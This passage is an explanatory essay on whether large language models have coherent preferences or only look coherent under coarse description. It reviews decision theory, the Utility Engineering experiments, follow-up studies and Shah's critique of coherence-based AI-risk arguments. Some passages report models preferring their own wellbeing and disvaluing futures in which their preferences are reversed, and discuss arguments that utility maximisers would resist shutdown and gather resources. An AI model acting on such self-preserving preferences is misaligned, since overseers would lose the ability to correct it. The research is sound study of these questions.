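# Do AI systems have coherent goals, or does coarse description make them look coherent?

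## Goals, coherence and levels of description

Researchers often describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as having preferences, values and goals. For evidence, they usually ask a model to choose between described outcomes thousands of times and look for a pattern in the answers. If the choices fit a single ranking of outcomes, they call the model's preferences coherent. Some well-known arguments about AI risk start from an agent that has perfectly coherent preferences and always picks the action that best satisfies them.

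Researchers cannot observe a model's ranking directly. They have to derive it from many single answers by averaging, merging and discarding them. Those steps might reveal an order that was already in the model, or they might create one. The idea of coherence in this debate comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and the idea of description comes from physics.

### Preferences and utility

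A preference is a comparison from somebody's point of view, as when Ann prefers tea to coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from statements of fact, and also from liking something, because a preference always compares two items.

Preferences form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Ann's preferences are incomplete if she can rank drinks but has no view on whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. Transitivity means that if Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. The standard example of the danger of intransitive preferences is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. A dealer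 can trade her from A to C, then to B, then back to A, which leaves her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less.

Whether completeness is a demanding condition depends on what a preference is. Many philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains choices, while others, along with many economists, treat it as only a pattern in those choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that on the second reading, completeness holds automatically whenever the agent has to choose. This matters for AI because researchers usually test a model's preferences by forced-choice elicitation, in which the model must pick one of two described outcomes. The model will then choose even between outcomes involving things as different as pandas and pyramids, so a single answer doesn't show whether it has a firm preference or picked arbitrarily.

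A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers, such as 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 300, 2 and 1 would represent the same preferences.

Measuring how strongly someone prefers one option to another requires looking at their choices between gambles. Suppose someone's favourite holiday destination is Cardiff, followed by Bangkok and then Amsterdam, and they are indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, the lottery's expected utility (its probability-weighted average utility) is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Since the person is indifferent between the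 lottery and Bangkok, Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. An expected utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences fit this description exactly when they are complete and transitive and meet two conditions on lotteries. Continuity requires that if Bangkok lies between the other two cities, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as Bangkok. Independence requires that mixing the same third prize into two options, at the same odds, never changes which is better. People break independence fairly often. Many would take a sure \$2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of \$2,500, a 66% chance of \$2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 33% chance of \$2,500 over a 34% chance of \$2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of \$2,400 removed from both options.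 No utility function fits both choices, so ordinary human behaviour is not fully coherent.

The theorem shows only that an observer can describe such an agent as maximising a quantity. It doesn't establish whether any such quantity plays a part in how the agent works.

### One question, many answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, so *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) treats a model's behaviour as a distribution over replies, which a researcher has to estimate by asking repeatedly. Developers can set the software to always take the most probable token instead. Even then, according to Thinking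 Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services do not reliably return the same text twice.

Even so, a model's answer can stay the same across many repetitions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered 20 opinion-survey questions under each of five personas, 50 times per combination. In 57 of the 100 combinations, it gave the same answer every time. In such cases, repeating the question adds very little, and any change in the answer would probably come from a change in the prompt.

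### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining means redescribing a system in less detail by treating different cases as the same. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook example of a gas. Physicists group together all the arrangements of molecules that produce the same temperature and pressure, then describe the gas by its temperature and pressure. Mathematically, this is a many-to-one map, in which each detailed state belongs to one group and many states share a group.

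A coarse description can still be true. The temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and no single molecule has a temperature. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, nonetheless counts temperature as an objective property with a definite range of use. The relative fluctuation around the average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of molecules. It is 10% for 100 molecules, so temperature describes the gas poorly, but only about three parts in a trillion for 10²³ molecules.

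Any way of sorting a system's states into groups is mathematically legitimate, but *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) notes that there is no reason to think every such grouping means something physically. Shalizi and Moore give an extreme example in *What Is a Macrostate?*, where every possible state goes into one group. The prediction that the system will still be in that group tomorrow is always correct, but worthless. By their standard, the choice of which quantities to track is subjective, but whether the groups contain everything in the system's past that helps to predict those quantities is a fact about the system. If extra detail would improve the predictions, the grouping is too coarse.

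Researchers coarse-grain AI models in at least four ways, often several at once.

They average over repeated samples and prompt wordings. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, usually put each question to a model ten times, did so with the two options in both orders, and pooled the counts. Averaging of this sort loses little when the answers hardly move. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine models choose among flights, restaurants and consumer products, and each model's favourites settled quickly under repetition and mostly survived changes of wording and order. (The models disagreed widely with each other.)

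Coarse descriptions also merge outcomes. "You save a child from terminal illness", one of the options in *Utility Engineering*, covers many situations that a model might rank differently if someone spelled them out. Merging can hide coherence as well as create it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest turns down an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes it when there is also an orange. Her choices are inconsistent if "an apple" counts as one outcome, but consistent if taking the last piece of fruit, which she avoids out of politeness, counts as a different outcome from taking an apple and leaving other fruit.

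Pooling answers across contexts and times is a separate step. A researcher who reports one preference for a model, whether it gets the question at the start of a conversation or 50 pages into a programming job, assumes that the difference does not matter. That assumption sometimes holds. For example, the rankings of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions within software-engineering material.

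Finally, people often treat many conversations or characters as one agent. A single model holds huge numbers of conversations at once and can write as almost anyone. Chandaria and colleagues relay the philosopher David Chalmers's list of what "it" might refer to when a user talks to a chatbot: the model, the hardware running it, a single conversation, or a virtual entity that persists across conversations. Measured preferences depend on this choice. Mazeika and colleagues told a model in one line that it was a particular politician and then measured its utilities. The correlation between the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump.

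Pooling the answers of several characters can even produce incoherence that none of them has. For example, a model might play three characters equally often, with the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Each ranking is transitive, but in the pooled answers A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Voting theorists call this cycle Condorcet's paradox.

### A preference of 62 to 38

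Much can depend on the simplest of these operations, as a hypothetical example shows. A researcher asks a model 100 times to choose between outcomes A and B, listing each outcome first in half of the questions.

| | Picks A | Picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A listed first (50 questions) | 50 | 0 |
| B listed first (50 questions) | 12 | 38 |
| All 100 questions | 62 | 38 |

The model chose A in 62 of 100 cases and whichever option came first in 88. "It prefers A" and "the order of the options decides most answers" are both true descriptions of these results. Someone who knew only the average would do best to guess A every time, but would be right less often than someone who always guessed the first option.

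The preference still seems to reflect the content of the options, though content matters much less than order. All 12 exceptions to the first-option rule went to A. A model whose answers depended only on position would have split them evenly between A and B.

The number 62, however, depends partly on how often the researcher lists A first. With A first in 90 questions out of 100, the same behaviour would give about 92 picks for A. With A first in only 10, it would give 10 + 0.24 × 90, or about 32, and the reported result would be that the model prefers B by 68 to 32. Equal weights seem right for order, because a pair of options has only two orders and neither has any bearing on which outcome is better, so balancing them cancels an irrelevant influence (though what order effects in real models mean is disputed). This reasoning is hard to extend to wording, because nobody has a list of all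 the ways to word a question, let alone the correct weight for each. The same problem applies to contexts and characters.

In the extreme case, a model always picks the first option, whatever it is. When its answers are averaged over both orders, every pair of outcomes ties. A ranking in which everything ties is complete and transitive, so the model passes the coherence test perfectly even though the outcomes never affected its answers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, describe the same problem for goals. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. They conclude that calling a system goal-directed always requires a further standard for which goals are meaningful. One candidate, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is roughly whether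 describing the system as having that goal is useful.

For AI models, the question is whether a regularity in a coarse description of their answers belongs to the system or is produced by the description and absent from the full record, which includes the wording, order, context and character behind each answer. Shalizi and Moore's standard suggests how to tell. A regularity in the system should keep predicting answers when the ignored details change, as with new wordings, a different mix of orders or another conversation. If the regularity comes from the description, it will fade or flip when a researcher picks other weights or groupings that are just as defensible. The figure of 62 to 38 fails this test because it flips with the mix of orders. A weaker claim does better. The model took A every time A came first, but took B only 76% of the time when B came first, and that comparison stays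 the same however many questions of each kind the researcher asks. We cannot tell from these 100 answers whether it would hold under a second wording.

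## The view that models have coherent value systems

The most thorough case that this kind of regularity belongs to the model is *Utility Engineering*, which Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2025 and presented later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that thousands of a language model's preferences largely fit a single ranking, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. They were arguing against the common assumption that a model's opinions are unconnected scraps of its training data. If that were true, a model might still have leanings on carbon taxes and pet parrots, but there would be no reason for thousands of such leanings to fit one ranking. They concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

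The argument has some force because the answers are independent samples. A person filling in a long questionnaire can remember earlier rankings and keep later ones consistent with them, but a model that gets each question separately has no access to its earlier answers. If thousands of separate answers agree, something constant across the questions must be producing the agreement, and the obvious candidate is the model. The wording of the question also stays constant, so a fair test has to vary that too.

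### From single letters to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. In each question, they showed a model two outcomes labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply with one letter.

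The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million answers per model, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often and estimated the utilities from the answers. Then they repeatedly added pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had been compared few times. This was more accurate than picking the same number of pairs at random. This makes sense, because the model's answer is easy to predict when one outcome has a much higher utility than the other, so asking adds little information.

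An ordinary utility function predicts the same choice every time, so it can't describe a model that picks the kayak in seven answers out of ten. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which each outcome's utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The language model behaves as if it draws one number from each outcome's curve and picks the outcome with the higher number. The probability that it picks x over y is then

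P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76. The model should pick x in roughly 76% of answers. A gap of 2 would raise that to 92%. So would less noise: with both variances at 0.1, a gap of 1 gives almost 99%.

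The software that fits these curves produces 500 means, and therefore a ranking, from any set of answers, so a ranking alone is not evidence of coherence. The evidence is held-out accuracy, the share of choices not used in the fitting that the fitted curves predict correctly. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any ranking will get at least one of those three choices wrong.

### The evidence for coherence

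Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 23 models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

More capable models were more decisive, meaning they picked the same outcome more consistently across variations of the same question. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign of completeness, because a forced choice always produces a preference, even when the model has no stable one. They concede that a model could be decisive even if its preferences were arranged at random, so they also looked for cycles like the stamp collector's. They sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated how often the preferences formed a cycle. A model that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below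 1%.

Coarse preferences could also produce a figure that low. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five equal tiers, from catastrophes at the bottom to medical breakthroughs at the top. It always prefers the higher tier and chooses at random between outcomes in the same tier. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they all come from one tier. About 4% of random triples do, and a quarter of those form cycles, so the overall rate is about 1%. A fitted ranking would also predict about 90% of this model's choices between random pairs, because only a fifth of pairs fall within a tier. A low rate of cycles is therefore strong evidence against a jumble of unconnected opinions, but we'd expect it even from a model with only five grades of good and bad.

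Held-out accuracy rose steadily with capability too, and the same caution applies to it.

The results on lotteries are harder to explain away. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about gambles such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each gamble as if it were one more outcome, then compared that utility with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. For an expected utility maximiser, the two are equal. The average difference shrank as models became more capable, even when the question gave no odds. In the more capable models, for example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

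This is good evidence because it compares two ways of measuring the strength of a model's preferences. In the example with Cardiff and Bangkok, the numbers came from choices between gambles. In a Thurstonian model, they come from how reliably the AI picks one outcome over another. These measures don't have to agree mathematically. A person might pick tea over coffee every morning yet refuse to take even a slight risk to get it. If the two scales roughly match, the most likely explanation is that both measure the same quantity. But the match is approximate, and although it tends to be closer in models with higher MMLU scores, there is plenty of scatter. The correlation between MMLU score and the size of the error was about −0.68 for the lotteries without stated odds.

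Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as a means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations, two endings, and the probability of getting from each start to each ending. Working hard, for instance, makes a promotion more likely. If a model values a starting situation for what it leads to, its utility should be predictable from the utilities of the endings and their probabilities. These predictions fit better for larger models. The fit became much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. A general liking for pleasant phrases would not obviously produce that difference.

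As further evidence, the paper reports that the models' free-form answers often match the option with the highest fitted utility and that their internal activations contain traces of these utilities.

The utilities of more capable models were also more alike, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learn from overlapping text. A sceptic could take this as evidence for the "parroting" view, since a model that had absorbed the ordinary human ranking of outcomes (cures above kayaks, and kayaks above asteroids) would look coherent too. Mazeika and colleagues answer that the ranking's structure matters more than its origin, because a ranking that covers everything can guide choices in a way that isolated biases can't. This answer is fair, though limited, since people get many of their values from the culture around them and we don't usually say that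 those values aren't theirs.

However, the ranking is fairly easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6% after two passes through about 10,000 questions. This is in slight tension with their finding that larger models give low utility to futures in which someone has reversed the models' strongest preferences. Evidently, a model can report disliking such a future in a questionnaire without being able to prevent it.

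### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues) reports the exchange rates at which GPT-4o would trade some lives for others. It found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. It also found that the model valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

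To get these rates, they first asked about different amounts of the same thing, such as different numbers of lives from each country, and fitted a separate utility to each amount. They then drew a smooth curve through the utilities for each country or group X:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the amount, and a and b are fitted separately for each group. On a logarithmic curve every doubling adds the same utility, so going from 1 life to 2 adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The exchange rate comes from the amounts at which two curves give the same utility. If the Japanese and American curves have the same slope a, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is e^((b for Japan − b for the US) / a). If a = 1 and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, that is e^2.3, or about 10.

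So the ten-to-one rate depends on every comparison used in the fit and on the choice of logarithmic curves, and GPT-4o did not give it as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues consider this indirectness a strength of the method, because GPT-4o may deny favouring one country over another when asked directly, and on their account the bias shows up only in the overall pattern. They also found that the curves fit the utilities closely, but they excluded any group whose curve missed by more than a set amount, which makes the fit look closer than it would across all the groups.

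Reading the rates literally is a problem because they are exponential in the gap between the curves. Suppose a model's utility barely rises with the number of lives saved, so that its slope is 0.1 rather than 1. A gap of only 0.23 now gives the same rate of ten to one. If both variances are 1, this model would pick one Japanese life over one American life just 56% of the time, which most people would call a slight preference. The exchange rate is still ten American lives because the model assigns nearly the same utility to saving one person as to saving ten, which is strange but has nothing to do with nationality. An exchange rate is therefore hard to interpret without the slope.

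The wording of the question is another difficulty, because it describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and doesn't mention what happens to the people in the option the model turns down. A model could reasonably treat the question as a choice between two pieces of news. News that doctors have saved 100 people from cholera in Switzerland is partly bad news, because it implies there is cholera in Switzerland. Someone might prefer the same news from a country where cholera is common, without thinking Swiss lives are worth less.

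The model also can't decline to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how much this matters, using GPT-4o and the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis. GPT-4o rated its preference between saving a person from one country and a person from another on a five-point scale, with "No preference" in the middle. It chose "No preference" for every pair of countries, which gave all 11 identical scores. When the middle option was removed, a hierarchy of countries reappeared.

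If GPT-4o had no leaning at all, its forced answers should have averaged out to a tie between countries, as they would for a model that always picks the first option. They didn't, so the experiment doesn't quite show that the forced choice created the hierarchy, though *Randomness, Not Representation* comes close to this conclusion. Many people would also choose "no preference" on a survey about nationality and still show a lean when pushed. But GPT-4o's "No preference" answers do cast doubt on the size of the effect. A model that really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones would be giving a very inaccurate answer each time it chose that option. A weak tie-breaker explains both sets of answers more simply.

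### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed stable when they changed how they asked the questions. They translated the questions from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They also asked "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of "Which option do you prefer?" and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. In the software-engineering test mentioned earlier, they tracked GPT-4o-mini's utilities for seven outcomes at ten points as the material got longer, and the utilities barely drifted.

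In each case they refitted the utilities and calculated the correlation between the old means and the new ones. The correlations were high, far above those for randomly generated utilities. A ranking that depended on the letter A or on the phrase "implied state of the world" would have produced low correlations, so the results rule out the simplest worry, that the ranking is an accident of one English sentence.

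Fitted means can correlate highly across wordings and still be quite unstable, because the correlation mostly reflects the big differences between outcomes. Suppose the means have a standard deviation of 1 across the 500 outcomes, and each new wording shifts each mean at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between two wordings would be 0.96, yet two outcomes whose true means are 0.2 apart would be ranked in the wrong order under about one wording in four. The asteroid would stay at the bottom under every wording. Comparisons between lives in different countries are close enough that they could flip, and a modest shift there could double or halve an exchange rate.

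The correlations also compare averages over repeated answers and both orders of the options, so they don't measure how predictable any single answer is. The software material was irrelevant to the questions that followed it. That it didn't change the utilities suggests they are robust to distraction, but doesn't show whether they would hold when the surrounding task gives the model a reason to choose differently.

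### Results on newer models

*Utility Engineering* tested only models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. None of them was close to the frontier by November 2025, as the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium (2025) pointed out when re-running the exchange-rate experiment on newer models. Arctotherium's first run compared groups by race, sex and other characteristics. Most models valued the lives of men, white people and agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, less than those of other groups. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, treated the groups about equally. A second run found differences by political affiliation.

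These runs show that GPT-4o is not the only model with unequal rates. The exception suggests that training on internet text does not inevitably produce them. But Arctotherium used the original method, so the runs have the same problems, and the choice of group names adds another. Much of the writing that mentions ICE agents is angry, so a low score might reflect that tone more than any view about whose life to save. "Undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" refer to largely the same people, so a model with a settled view of what those people's lives are worth should give both names the same rate.

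Other researchers have tightened the fitting procedure. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) holds back 5% of pairs for testing and checks that saving more members of the same group gets a higher utility than saving fewer. Exchange rates make no sense if utility doesn't rise with the number saved.

The most informative follow-up, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), varied the task models were doing when they were asked to choose between outcomes. It tested five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, AI gaining resources or freedoms, and the model's own shutdown or modification. The models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all, and could reason briefly before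 answering. The researchers asked about every pair ten times in each order in each of the five conditions, for a total of 122,500 choices per model.

The rankings were broadly similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from two different tasks. This supports Mazeika and colleagues on newer models and under a harder test than theirs. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two of the tasks, and rankings within the human life category were among the least stable. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when the model was writing a school essay, in two regions when it was writing a video script, and in none under the other three conditions.

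Exchange rates varied a lot across the five conditions. Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two fitted utilities, with "no change" set at zero, which is simpler than the original paper's definition. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that spread would appear by chance, because the comparison picks the two most extreme of five noisy estimates, and because ratios become erratic when the denominator is near zero. Any two conditions typically differed by a factor of about 1.55. Even so, at the median, the dollar price of a human life nearly doubled from one task to another, which is hard to reconcile with a model having one such price.

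Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to the task, with a median factor of 3.68, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive, with 1.69. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this is the opposite of what we'd expect if models developed a single, increasingly firm set of values as they became more capable.

A defender of the coherent-values view could reply that a speechwriter who picks different examples for different audiences may still have stable values of her own. Trhlik and colleagues told the models to reason within the task they were given, and their experiment doesn't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user wants. If only the estimate changed, one ranking could underlie all five sets of answers. But the answers given with no task, the condition Mazeika and colleagues used, could also reflect the model's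 estimate of what the user wants. The rankings in that condition were further from the rest than those in any other condition except the Reddit post, so there is no special reason to treat them as the model's own preferences.

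## The view that coherence comes from the description

The shifting rankings that Trhlik and colleagues measured become coherent if "preventing a death, in a school essay" and "preventing a death, in a video script" count as two different outcomes. The model then no longer puts the same outcome in two places, and its answers fit a single ranking of a longer list. But any set of answers can be made coherent this way if the outcomes are split finely enough. Several philosophers and AI researchers have concluded from facts like this that coherence, and the goals people infer from it, come from the description of a system and not from the system itself.

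### Any behaviour maximises something

The basic result takes two lines to prove. In a deterministic system, past observations and actions determine what the system does next. For any such system, we can assign a utility of 1 to every complete history in which it acts as it actually would, and 0 to every other history.

1. Whatever the world does, the system's behaviour leads to a history with utility 1.
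2. No history has a utility above 1, so no other behaviour has a higher expected utility.

The proof doesn't depend on what the system is or how it works, so it applies to a chess program, a rock, and the model that always picks the first option. Averaging over both orders of the options made that model look indifferent between all outcomes, but under the new description it has one overriding preference, to pick the first option.

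The construction treats entire histories as outcomes, including the system's own actions, which is about as detailed as a description can get. So a fine description can make a system look coherent, just as a coarse one can. Two choices can contradict each other only if the same outcome appears in both, which never happens when outcomes are so specific that none recurs. Merging all outcomes into one also rules out contradiction, because it leaves no differences between outcomes to choose on.

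The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form 124,750 pairs. Suppose that "a kayak, when the alternative was a job at McDonald's" counts as a different outcome from "a kayak, when the alternative was a fall in global poverty", and likewise for every other pair. There would then be 249,500 outcomes, each appearing in only one question, and some ranking would perfectly fit any set of answers, even coin flips. But answers to 100,000 of the questions wouldn't help predict the rest, so held-out accuracy would be 50%. For capable models, held-out accuracy was much higher than that with the original 500 outcomes, so this way of counting outcomes can't be what makes them look coherent.

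### Shah's argument about AI risk

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the result to criticise a common argument about AI risk. The argument starts from the claim that a very capable AI won't make choices that let others exploit it, the way the dealer exploited the stamp collector. On this argument, the AI must therefore maximise expected utility, and an expected utility maximiser will gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off.

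Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, summarises Shah's objection. Every behaviour maximises some utility function, but not every behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals. Shah's example is a robot that simply twitches. It maximises the utility function that gives 1 to whatever its twitches in fact bring about and 0 to everything else, but it doesn't want to twitch for as long as possible. A robot that did want this could be dangerous, because it would have a reason to protect its power supply.

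The objection is sound, but it rules out only one argument that coherence leads to danger. Developers might still build AI systems with goals because such systems are useful, and Shah has never denied this. Shah wrote in reply to Fernandez that the aim was to get people to base their arguments about risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence pushes AI systems towards consistently acting to make certain favoured outcomes more likely. Even if Grace is right, such a push doesn't prove that AI systems will have goals, and nobody can infer a goal just from the existence of a utility function that fits a system's behaviour.

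### Maurice and the mountains

Philosophers discussed this problem in human preferences long before anyone raised it about AI. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a traveller called Maurice, whose choices form a cycle. He chooses Rome over a mountaineering trip because mountains frighten him, and he chooses staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses the mountaineering trip over staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly not to go.

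Maurice has a decent defence. Staying at home after refusing the mountains makes him a coward, and staying at home after refusing Rome doesn't, so to him these are different outcomes. With four outcomes instead of three, his choices fit a ranking:

home, having refused Rome > Rome > the mountains > home, having refused the mountains

The same repair works for the dinner guest who wouldn't take the last apple. But it makes Maurice consistent partly by giving him a preference that no choice could test. The new ranking implies that he prefers staying at home after refusing Rome to staying at home after refusing the mountains. He could never choose between these two, because someone whose only options are to stay at home has refused neither trip.

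Broome was arguing more broadly against the moderate Humean view that rationality requires people's preferences to be consistent but doesn't determine what they should prefer. If Maurice can split an outcome in two whenever his preferences look inconsistent, so can everyone, and the consistency requirement rules nothing out. Broome proposed allowing a split only where the difference between two outcomes makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This might allow a split based on cowardice, but not one based on the colour of the ticket. But then rationality does limit what people may care about, which the moderate Humean denies.

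James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) gives the agent more say in whether two options count as the same. Dreier points out that behaviour alone can never show that someone's preferences are intransitive, because the options on one occasion are never quite the same as those on the next. We also have to know whether the person treated them as different. If she didn't, her choices really do conflict.

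There is no agreed way to limit redescription. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* reviews the main attempts and finds that each makes the requirements of rationality either too permissive or unjustified. It proposes that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that those requirements are not universal. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humean against Broome but concedes a good deal. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice captures everything relevant to the agent, so it doesn't address whether the description is legitimate.

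Researchers who test language models make Broome's kind of judgement all the time, usually without comment. When they average over the order of the options, they treat "a kayak, listed first" and "a kayak, listed second" as one outcome, and Broome's rule supports them. It is harder to judge whether a change of task makes an outcome different. A school essay might call for different examples from a Reddit post, but it is hard to see why the task should change what a life is worth. On Broome's rule, the rankings that moved between tasks would count as inconsistent, unless they actually reflected what suited each text. Dreier's method helps less here, because if a researcher asks a model whether it was treating two outcomes as different, the answer is another output to interpret.

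### Beliefs and goals for every machine

Shah's construction deals with deterministic behaviour and ignores beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) covers any system that takes inputs and produces outputs, including systems that behave partly at random. The intentional stance is Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The paper shows when an observer can do this without contradiction.

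Their main tool is the teleo-environment, an imaginary world with a goal built in. For example, a robot might be connected to a simulator that receives its movements and sends back sensor readings. The simulator also lights a lamp, hidden from the robot, to mark success. The robot's behaviour is optimal for this simulator if no other behaviour makes the lamp more likely to light at least once. An observer may then describe the robot as believing that it lives in the simulated world and trying to light the lamp. The simulated world doesn't have to resemble the real one, because it represents the beliefs the observer attributes to the robot, and those beliefs can be false.

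Every system is optimal for at least one such world. If the lamp never lights whatever the system does, all behaviours are equally good, so even a rock is optimal. This interpretation is trivial because it fits every system equally well. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask when beliefs and a goal specify a system uniquely, meaning that only its behaviour is optimal. They prove that such an interpretation exists if and only if the system is deterministic.

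Both halves of this theorem have fairly simple explanations. For a deterministic system, suppose a lamp has a one-in-two chance of lighting at each step until the system first deviates from its actual behaviour, after which the lamp can never light. A system that never deviates will eventually light the lamp with probability 1, while one that deviates at the tenth step gets only nine chances, so its probability is 1 − 1/512. Any deviation lowers the probability of lighting the lamp, so the system's actual behaviour is the only optimal one.

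A random system might go left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time at some junction. Its probability of success is the weighted average of the probabilities for always going left and always going right. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it averages, so at least one of the fixed behaviours does at least as well. Even when the random behaviour is optimal, a fixed behaviour is therefore optimal too.

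Systems with limited abilities are an exception. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) illustrate this in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. A driver has to take the second of two identical exits to get home but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she takes the wrong exit, and if she never does, she misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gets her home a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do.

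Far-fetched interpretations need not break down as the observer keeps watching. If a system with no such limits is optimal for an imaginary world now, its later behaviour is optimal for an updated version of that world. The update is the ordinary Bayesian one, except that it also assumes success hasn't happened yet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a robot has already lit a lamp and is now in room X, where button A would light it again. Otherwise it failed and is in room Y, where only button B works. The rooms look identical. Since only the first success counts, the robot should press B. An observer who arrives at this point could say that the robot is sure it's in room Y, or that it thinks room X is nine times as likely but has nothing left to gain there. Both interpretations fit the behaviour, so the observer can't work out what the robot believes without first deciding what the robot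 wants.

McGregor and colleagues describe the result about deterministic systems as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". Checking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for something isn't enough to determine whether the system is an agent, which is a challenge for Bayesian methods for distinguishing agents from other systems by their behaviour. But the theorem concerns which interpretations are possible, and they acknowledge that their framework provides no way to tell which of these is better. They suspect it would rarely, if ever, be useful to explain a real agent by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does.

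### Frames, mice and cheese

Abel and colleagues extend this idea from goals to agency in general. Under the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that all four properties depend on the observer's choices, which together make up a reference frame.

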